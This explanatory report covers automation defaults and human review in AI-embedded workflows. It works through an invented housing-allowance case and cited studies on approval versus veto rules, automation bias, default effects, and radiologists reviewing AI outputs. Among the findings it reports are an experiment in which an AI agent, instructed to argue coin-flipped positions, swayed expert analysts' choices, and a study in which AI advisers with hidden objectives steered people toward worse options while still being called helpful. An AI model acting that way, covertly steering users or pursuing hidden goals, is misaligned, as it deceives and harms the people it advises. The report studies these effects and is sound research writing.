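# Automation defaults and human review in AI-embedded workflows

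## What is an automation default, and where do defaults sit in a workflow?

An automation default is a setting that determines what a workflow does when nobody intervenes. A workflow is the series of steps that takes a case from arrival to outcome, for example a job application from upload to interview, or a software change from first draft to release. Organisations now use AI systems in many workflows to read documents, score cases, draft text or carry out actions. Somebody then has to decide which steps run on their own, which outputs a person must see first, and which result stands if that person does nothing.

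These settings take four forms:

- What starts a step. A trigger is the condition that makes a system act or produce an output without anyone asking, such as the arrival of a form.
- Whether a person must see the output. A review gate is a point where the workflow waits for a person before an output takes effect. Often a routing threshold decides which cases get there. It is the score or rule that separates outputs the system acts on automatically from those it sends to a person.
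- Which result comes preset. The default result is the outcome that stands unless a person changes it, such as a recommendation already filled in on the screen.
- What happens if nobody answers in time. Under an approval rule, the system acts only after a person says yes. Under a veto rule, it acts unless a person stops it.

### One claim from form to letter

An invented case shows where each of these sits. Dana claims a housing allowance from her city. Households qualify if their regular income is under €2,000 a month, and Dana earns €1,700, so she qualifies. In March her employer also paid her €900 in back wages. Under the rules, the office must ignore this money because it is a one-off payment. The March payslip is the only one Dana has when she fills in the form, and she ticks a box to say that April's will follow.

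At intake, the form's arrival is the trigger. A model starts work at once, without waiting for April, and records an income of €2,600.

At the scoring step, the model estimates a 0.8 probability that Dana is over the limit. The office pays every claim that scores below 0.3 without human review and sends the rest to a caseworker. Dana's score is above that routing threshold, so the file goes to a review gate.

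At the recommendation step, the default result for any score above 0.5 is a decision box filled with "refuse" and a stock paragraph of reasons.

At sign-off, a caseworker called Omar has five working days to change the decision. If he doesn't, it becomes final, so the office is using a veto rule. Omar is off sick that week and nobody has taken over his queue.

In the last step, a final decision triggers a letter overnight, with no gate in front of it, and the letter tells Dana that she earns too much. Nobody has read her file, although a diagram of the process would show a caseworker at the sign-off step. The office could say that it keeps a "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that this phrase covers very different set-ups, and that they can fail in ways the human cannot control.

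Now keep the model, keep Omar off sick, and change one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | New setting | What happens to Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | As above | She gets a refusal after five working days |
| Trigger | Scoring waits until the file is complete | April's payslip arrives, the score drops to 0.2, and the office pays her |
| Review gate | A clerk must read every refusal letter before it goes out | The clerk may notice that the form gives €1,700 and the letter €2,600 |
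| Default result | The decision box starts at "pay" | The office pays her, along with a neighbour who has the same score and really does earn €2,600 |
| Time limit | Approval rule: no decision without Omar | Her claim sits in the queue, with no refusal and no money |

The model misreads Dana's income in four of the five rows. She gets a refusal in one of them, or two if the clerk is careless.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sketches five versions of an AI agent, meaning a system that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. The model, tools, environment and user's request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) are the same in all five. In the most hands-on version, the user runs the research while the agent suggests search terms. In a middle version, the agent plans and does the work, consulting the user along the way. In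 the last, the user only watches. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent check with its user before every action.

### Approval and veto

An approval rule and a veto rule produce the same decisions if Omar opens every file on time and decides it on its merits, and they differ only when he does nothing.

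The approval rule is mostly the safe one for an action that does damage, like deleting a database, because the database stays intact if nobody acts. It is less clearly safe in Dana's case. Under an approval rule, she gets no allowance while Omar is away, and she has no decision to appeal.

People do seem to treat required sign-off and an optional veto as different in kind. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and coded the replies on a five-level scale. At level three, AI may do the work but a developer has to sign off before it takes effect. At level four, AI goes ahead and the developer may veto. Of 1,535 replies, 74% stopped at required sign-off or lower, 10% went as far as the optional veto, and 16% accepted full automation. The odds of giving up required sign-off rose by about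 20% for each standard deviation increase in how mentally demanding developers found a task. This is slightly worrying if demanding tasks are also the ones where mistakes are hard to spot. However, these are stated preferences from one company, inferred from short free-text answers, and the developers may behave differently at work.

A veto is also harder to use than it sounds. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only for exceptions. They took working controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents under the proposed rules. Stepping in early was hard to justify because it reduced airspace capacity and there was little evidence of trouble yet, but stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already going wrong. Automatic alerts didn't solve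 this because designers typically set the alert threshold too early or too late. Omar faces a slower version of the same trade-off, since he can ask Dana for another payslip, but waiting for it uses up some of the five days.

An approval rule can fail because the person approves everything. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses "quasi-automation" for a process that is fully automated except for a human rubber stamp. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as active involvement by at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Dana's claim had no such oversight, and it would probably have had little more if Omar had been at his desk and clicked once to confirm the pre-filled refusal.

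### How to describe what a reviewer does

Suppose Omar is back at work and reviews 1,000 recommendations over a year, of which 100 are wrong. He changes 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, for a total of 105.

His catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, is 60%. His false override rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. His override rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly, is 10.5%.

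A colleague with an identical pile also changes 105 recommendations, of which 15 were wrong and 90 were right. The override rate is again 10.5%, but the catch rate is 15% and the false override rate is 10%. Because the only options are to pay or refuse, changing a correct recommendation always creates an error. Omar's review therefore leaves 85 wrong decisions and the colleague's leaves 175, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the pile.

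An office can calculate the override rate from its logs, but it can't tell these two people apart by that rate alone. To calculate the other two rates, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

Two more terms describe why a reviewer might leave a wrong result in place. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The default effect is the change in people's choices caused by which option is preset. The two can easily occur together, as when Omar confirms a "refuse" that the model filled in, but each can also occur without the other. Omar could show a default effect even if he knew a coin toss had filled the box, and he could show automation bias if the box were empty and the model's advice were printed beside it.

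### Levels of automation, and what one number leaves out

Engineers have been ranking these arrangements since the 1970s. The best-known ranking goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT report on controlling underwater vehicles remotely. It has ten levels, described here from a later version by Sheridan that appears in the National Research Council's study of air traffic control, *Flight to the Future* (1997). At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, a shortlist, and a single suggestion, respectively. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts and then informs the human always, only on request, or only when its program calls for it, respectively. At level 10 it acts alone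 and ignores the human.

The approval rule is level 5 and the veto rule is level 6. Dana's sign-off step is clearly level 6, but her claim as a whole is harder to place because the office automated some parts of it much more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, deal with this by splitting the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) and giving each its own level. In Dana's case, the first two stages are fully automatic. The system then suggests an action and carries it out unless Omar objects.

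That is an improvement, but it still leaves out several things, including the content of the default result and the trigger. A veto rule that defaults to "refuse" and one that defaults to "pay" are both level 6, but they lead to opposite outcomes for Dana if nobody intervenes. On triggers, an experimental thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, varied whether the computer suggested switching automation on or imposed it. When the automation helped people gather information, they performed better if the computer only suggested switching it on.

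*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates whether an action can be undone from whether it needs approval. A designer decides whether a person must approve the action, while reversibility is a property of the action itself and depends on what the tool does and what a rollback would take. The city can reverse Dana's refusal in a minute, but that won't help her much if she has already lost her flat.

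A level of automation also doesn't specify whether the human can overrule the machine. The National Research Council gives the example of flight envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. On the Airbus A320, pilots could override it only by switching off certain flight computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 had soft limits that the crew could exceed.

Scales of this kind are still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces its autonomy levels back to Sheridan and Verplank. But the same number can mean different things on different scales, partly because some rank the agent's performance, others its role, and others the user's role (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). Level three means a shortlist of options for Sheridan, required sign-off for Choudhuri and colleagues, and an agent that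 takes the lead and consults its user for Feng and colleagues. Readers therefore need to know which scale a policy or sales brochure is using to interpret a level number in it.

### Who chooses the settings

Three parties set the defaults in Dana's case. The vendor shipped the product with the pre-filled box and the overnight letters. An administrator at the city chose the 0.3 threshold and the five-day limit, perhaps to meet a target for processing times. Omar, the individual user, can choose whether his reminders arrive by email, though the refusal goes out under his name.

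*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that an organisation decide how much autonomy to allow an application by asking how much accountability it is willing to assume for it. That seems sensible for the organisation as a whole, but it doesn't determine which person inside it answers for the result. In practice, this is often someone who had no say in the settings.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who used AI systems in their jobs. The doctors treated the AI as an assistant and made the final call. The five bank workers had to explain to customers the loan decisions made by automated underwriting software, often without knowing the reasons. Two branch managers described denials involving bankruptcies that followed a medical event or a natural disaster, where they believed from experience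 that relevant circumstances had been left out. The software gave them few ways to record the exception or change the outcome.

The management cases include a default set by colleagues' expectations rather than by software settings. Formally, a recruiting director worked under an approval rule and was free to reject the AI's recommendation. But colleagues treated the recommendation as the starting point, and anyone who disagreed had to justify disagreeing to the team. Picking another option, the director said, "feels like the decision that needs defending." Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is. Staff also didn't always follow the default. A crew member at a multinational chain said someone would come in to check that staff were following the scheduling system, and they would follow it for a while, then go back to doing what they wanted.

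## Why do people keep the result a system gives them?

The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could reject the AI's recommendation, but anyone who did so had to justify the decision to the team. Avoiding blame is one reason people keep a preset result. At least three others are that changing the result takes effort, that people may read it as advice, and that they may judge every alternative against it. The cause matters because a remedy for one can fail to address the others. A bigger "change" button won't help Omar, the caseworker in Dana's housing claim, if he leaves "refuse" in place because he thinks the office recommends it.

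### Defaults before AI

Much of the evidence on defaults comes from choices that involve no AI, and the best-known example is organ donation. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared European countries with opposite consent rules. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting in four countries where they had to sign up as donors, compared with between 86% and nearly 100% in seven where they had to object.

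Those countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and then to confirm or change their donor status there. When the default was "not a donor", 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% when it was "donor". Another group had no default and had to pick, and 79% chose to donate.

The group without a default shows which preset changed people's choices. With no default, 79% chose to be donors. The "donor" preset raised that only to 82%, while the "not a donor" preset lowered it to 42%. Someone who compared only the two presets would see a 40-point gap but couldn't tell which preset caused it.

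Actual donations rose much less than consent. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out rules were associated with about 16% more donors. Relatives and hospitals also affect whether a donation happens, and the form's default doesn't bind them.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average default effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing an option. Most studies found a positive effect, but several found no significant one, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Because results varied so much, the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular pre-filled box. Effects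 were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people saw the default as an endorsement or as the status quo.

The estimated effect of defaults may also be too high. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open, and researchers disagree about how much selective publication has inflated the reported effects of nudges in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. After they corrected for selective publication, the average was 0.04, with an interval that reached zero. They added that the effects varied so much that some nudges could still work well.

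In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, published or not. Those trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. However, their comparison includes almost no default changes, so it mostly covers reminders, simpler letters and similar nudges.

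Missing results don't always make an effect look larger than it is. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) traced 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance between 2015 and 2017. Only 42% had publicly available results eight to nine years later, but 64% of those results were null, and there was little sign that null results were more likely to be missing. The sample covers economics in general, and researchers who register their hypotheses may be unusually careful.

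0.68 is probably an overestimate, but the default effect looks well supported. Some field results are too large for selective publication to explain. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86% among people hired after the change and 49% among those hired in the year before it.

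### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Effort is the simplest explanation. Omar can keep "refuse" by clicking once or doing nothing, but to change it he has to read the file, reach his own answer and write new reasons. If effort is the cause, he should change more decisions when doing so takes less work, for example when the screen also offers a stock paragraph of reasons for "pay". Who set the default and whether anyone will see his choice should make no difference.

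Most of this effort is probably thinking, and it takes away from other work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals with varying data-science skills use the same AI agent on the same hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less so they could break the task down and examine the agent's output. The sample is small, but an employer who counts finished tasks would have rated the more careful participants lower.

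People may also keep a default because they read it as advice, and often they would be right to. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, put people in the position of a policymaker choosing a donation rule. Those who favoured donation were more likely to make "donor" the default, so a default carries information about what its author thinks. Telling people where the default came from would test this explanation. If Omar learns that a coin toss filled the box, he should stop treating the default as advice, even though changing the decision takes as much effort as before.

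People should also be more influenced by advice from a source they trust. In DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors, an AI diagnosis changed the doctors' estimates of the risk of a urinary tract infection less than an equivalent rapid test did. The doctors gave the AI diagnosis less weight because of its source.

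A default can work as a reference point even when nobody treats it as advice. If the screen already shows "refuse", choosing "pay" means departing from it, and people tend to give more weight to the possible losses from departing than to the possible gains. When the default is a number, people start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The sign that a default is working as a reference point is that it still influences people who know it is arbitrary and can change it without effort. Its influence should shrink if people commit to their own answer before they see the default.

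The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed them as much as undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement. Some of the effect could be reasonable, though, because a real asking price is some evidence of a house's value.

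People may also keep a system's result to avoid blame. If Omar keeps a wrong "refuse", he can point to the system, but if he changes it to "pay" and that turns out to be wrong, the mistake is his alone. A judge who departs from a bail recommendation runs a similar risk. An office could test this explanation by keeping the screen the same and changing which decisions reviewers have to explain. If it is right, Omar should keep more defaults when a manager examines only the results he changes than when the manager examines the results he keeps and changes equally.

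One experiment comes close to isolating shared responsibility as a cause. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group gave managers identical work, labeled as coming from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers review the work less carefully once they think of the AI as a coworker. The work and the effort of correcting it were the same under each label, so neither effort nor a reference point explains the difference very well. Managers may have felt that a coworker shared the responsibility, or they may have trusted a coworker more, in which case they were treating the work as advice.

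### An agent whose opinions came from a coin flip

Unlike Dana's claim, many decisions at work have no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 27, 2026) starts from the premise that such decisions depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts who work with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software, still make these decisions themselves.

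Fifty professional analysts received data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to everyone or discontinue it. The board would accept a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four analytical choices to reach a recommendation, and each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points.

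For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option. It could not lie, invent data or hide results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. A coin flip also decided which way the agent leaned on the final recommendation. The analysts knew none of this.

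Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the Chinese technology outlet behind 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the result for each choice:

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
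| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences (compare changes over time between farms with and without the service) | Compare levels directly, adjusting for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. This corresponds to a shift of 72 percentage points in their choices (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

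An analyst could have asked for the other method in one sentence, and the agent would have written the code. The effort of thinking may have mattered more. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. The agent stated its view first in 77% of decisions, when many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet. Cornelißen compares this to the first number that somebody mentions in a meeting.

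A reference point can't fully explain why people keep a system's result, though. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. When the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. Anchoring should have kept these analysts at their own starting point, so switching looks more like taking advice. One of them spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then gave way on hearing the agent's objections.

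Avoiding blame seems the weakest explanation here. Someone who follows an agent in order to blame it later has a reason to mention it, but when the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most (77%) repeated its arguments, some nearly word for word, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But nobody's job depended on these answers, so the trial is limited evidence about offices where someone's job would. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

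The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done. Those who followed every lean rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, close to the average of 73 for the rest. As Turner points out, asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent leaned towards a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, and when it leaned the other way, 36% did. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the shift at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This is not very reassuring, because by the time analysts reached the recommendation, the earlier choices had largely produced an estimate that was either above or below the board's bar. In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations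 to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A review gate placed only at the final recommendation would therefore come too late to protect it.

The main result, a 72-point shift, is well supported even with 50 participants, since the bottom of the interval is still 60 points. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to fit the data. This is unlikely to matter for an effect that large, but it matters more for the borderline results.

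IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. However, the sample is too small to establish who is immune. A study this size could easily miss a moderate benefit from experience, especially as nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less.

The set-up also favoured the agent. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. An agent without such instructions may argue less forcefully, and analysts working in a familiar field may challenge it more.

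### The flip rate

The 72-point figure is a flip rate. For a choice between options A and B, its definition is:

flip rate = P(A chosen when A is favoured) − P(A chosen when B is favoured)

A flip rate of 0 means the system's lean makes no difference on average, and a flip rate of 100 points means it determines every choice. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, where the lean was a preset, the flip rate was 40 points (82% minus 42%).

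Agreement, the share of people who end up with the favoured option, is a different number. With balanced arms, meaning that the coin favours A for half the people and B for the other half, agreement is the average of two shares:

agreement = ½ × P(A chosen when A is favoured) + ½ × P(B chosen when B is favoured)

Everyone picks either A or B, so P(B chosen when B is favoured) equals 1 − P(A chosen when B is favoured). Substituting that in gives:

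agreement = ½ + ½ × flip rate

A flip rate of 0.72 means agreement of 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86, so the 72 points and the 86% are the same finding on two scales.

The 86% overstates the share of decisions that the agent changed, because it includes some that matched the agent by luck. If nobody does the opposite of what the agent favours just to be contrary, 72% of the decisions depended on the coin, and the other 28% would have come out the same either way. Half of that 28% happened to match the agent, and adding those 14 points to the 72 gives 86.

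The simple conversion between flip rate and agreement fails when the system favours one option more often than the other. Suppose A is popular, so that 97% choose it when the system favours it and 25% still choose it when the system favours B. The flip rate is 72 points and balanced agreement is 86%, as before. If the system favours A for 80% of people, agreement rises to almost 93%, although the system's influence hasn't changed. In the extreme case, a system that always suggests what people would have picked anyway gets 100% agreement with no influence. Acceptance rates from ordinary workplace logs have this problem, so measuring the flip rate in a live system requires somebody to vary the default.

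### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Recommendations can also affect how much evidence a person wants before saying yes, and a count of correct answers may not reveal this. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before acting.

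Suppose two caseworkers each review 100 ineligible and 100 eligible housing claims. The first refuses only on strong evidence, and she refuses 50 of the ineligible claims and 16 of the eligible ones. The second refuses more readily, rejecting 84 of the ineligible claims and 50 of the eligible ones. Both make 66 mistakes, but the second wrongly refuses 50 people like Dana, compared with 16 for the first.

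The formulas use the hit rate H (here, the share of ineligible claims refused) and the false alarm rate F (the share of eligible claims refused). Z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Both caseworkers have a sensitivity of about 1. The first has a criterion of about +0.5 and the second about −0.5. A lower criterion means that less evidence is enough.

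In March 2026, Benk and Miller used these measures in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*). Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI help. Three groups got recommendations that were right 70% of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got the tools but no recommendations.

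Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the decision threshold (criterion) did. Compared with people working alone, the threshold was 0.19 lower for those who got a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who also got exploration tools, and 0.34 lower for those who got an explanation. People who got the tools without a recommendation showed no significant change in threshold, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got a bare recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

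A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. Participants without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved people towards the middle. Whether that helps depends on which mistake does more harm, and in a benefits office that may well be a wrongful refusal. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and the shifts were much smaller than in the caseworker example, but a manager who tracked only accuracy would still have missed them.

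### When keeping the default makes sense

Keeping a default is often the right thing to do. Reviewers whose corrections do more harm than good, like Omar's colleague in the earlier example, should keep the system's result.

Knowing when to keep a system's result is difficult. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they didn't know when to defer to it and often overrode its confident predictions.

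The coin-flip trial also provides evidence against taking the agent away. Eleven further analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used AI. The groups were not randomized and 11 is very few, so the gap may partly reflect who chose to work alone. But an analyst who let the agent pick between two defensible methods and got working code in return may have made a reasonable trade-off.

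Keeping the result is a worse choice if whoever set the default has different goals from the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions such as buying a fitness tracker. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and most people still called them helpful. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that following the advice was wise.

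In that experiment, the researchers could say which option was best. Catch rates and false override rates also require a right answer, so they can't be calculated when the choice is between measuring yield per hectare and per unit of cost. An analyst who accepted all four options the agent leaned toward made no mistake by that standard, and as Cornelißen notes, a review that looks only for errors would pass the work. The flip rate doesn't require a right answer. It measures how far the system determined the choice, but not whether the choice was good or who should have made it.

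An AI agent's prior beliefs can influence which analysis it chooses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were given prior beliefs and told to analyse data, but not asked for any particular result. The agents explored different analyses and tended to pick final ones that fitted their assigned beliefs. Agents without assigned beliefs can also favour certain choices. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran their agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams use that agent and reach the same conclusion, a board might mistake their results for ten independent opinions, when most of the agreement could come from one model's default.

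## How well do reviewers catch wrong outputs, and what helps them?

Most outputs that reach a review gate have a right answer, unlike the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. Examples include whether a woman has breast cancer and whether Dana's regular income is under €2,000. Researchers can plant errors in such outputs and count how many reviewers catch. Reviewers mostly do poorly. In one experiment with radiologists and another with primary care doctors, participants got between a fifth and just under half of the faulty cases right, depending on the experiment and their experience.

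### Why errors get past people

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they say something is there.

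Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

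A better model makes fewer errors, so its reviewers get less practice at finding them. Experiments in which a quarter or a third of the outputs are wrong may therefore overstate how many errors people would catch at work.

Reviewers are often short of time, and a badly chosen rule for when the AI runs can make this worse. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, whose software drafted an answer to every patient message. They used 19.4% of the drafts. About 80% of the messages never received a reply, so most of the drafts were unnecessary, and opening them took attention from the rest. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, which suggests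 that faulty drafts can also take longer to deal with.

Reviewers may also miss errors in fluent writing. People tend to take clumsy prose as a sign of careless thinking, and language models rarely write clumsily, even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

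A reviewer also needs something to check the output against. Omar could catch the mistake in Dana's claim by comparing the model's figure of €2,600 with her form. If his screen showed only the model's summary, he could judge only whether €2,600 was a plausible income. It is, so being more careful wouldn't help him catch the mistake.

The cause that researchers have studied most in medicine is that reviewers see the system's answer before they have one of their own.

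### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

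| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a rough average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Since the suggestions were right 70% of the time, on these averages the two less experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced group would have done about the same.

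Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that nobody in the experiment read the scans without AI, so some of the 12 may simply have been difficult. The AI was also simulated, and a deployed product would probably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

A later British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), supplies the missing baseline by testing the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

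On scans where the AI raised false alarms, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with AI. It should have fallen if they had simply copied the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal scan on which the software had marked three regions, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. The AI may also have made them more reluctant to flag anything, which would explain both results.

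Eye tracking showed that on the cancers the software missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is small next to a 32-point drop in sensitivity, so looking less is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The exact figures deserve some caution because the study had ten readers, nearly half the AI outputs in the test set were wrong, and the unaided round always came first.

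AI support can still make radiologists more accurate overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, there was no evidence of a change in average reading time, and the radiologists spent longer looking at the regions that contained real lesions. Taib and colleagues reported on the cases where the software was wrong, but a hospital also benefits from the cases where it is right.

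Experience seems to help reviewers, but how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. In Dratsch's study, however, very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

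### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 practising primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Every message came with an AI draft that the doctor could send, edit or discard, and four of the drafts contained a planted factual error or a harmful omission.

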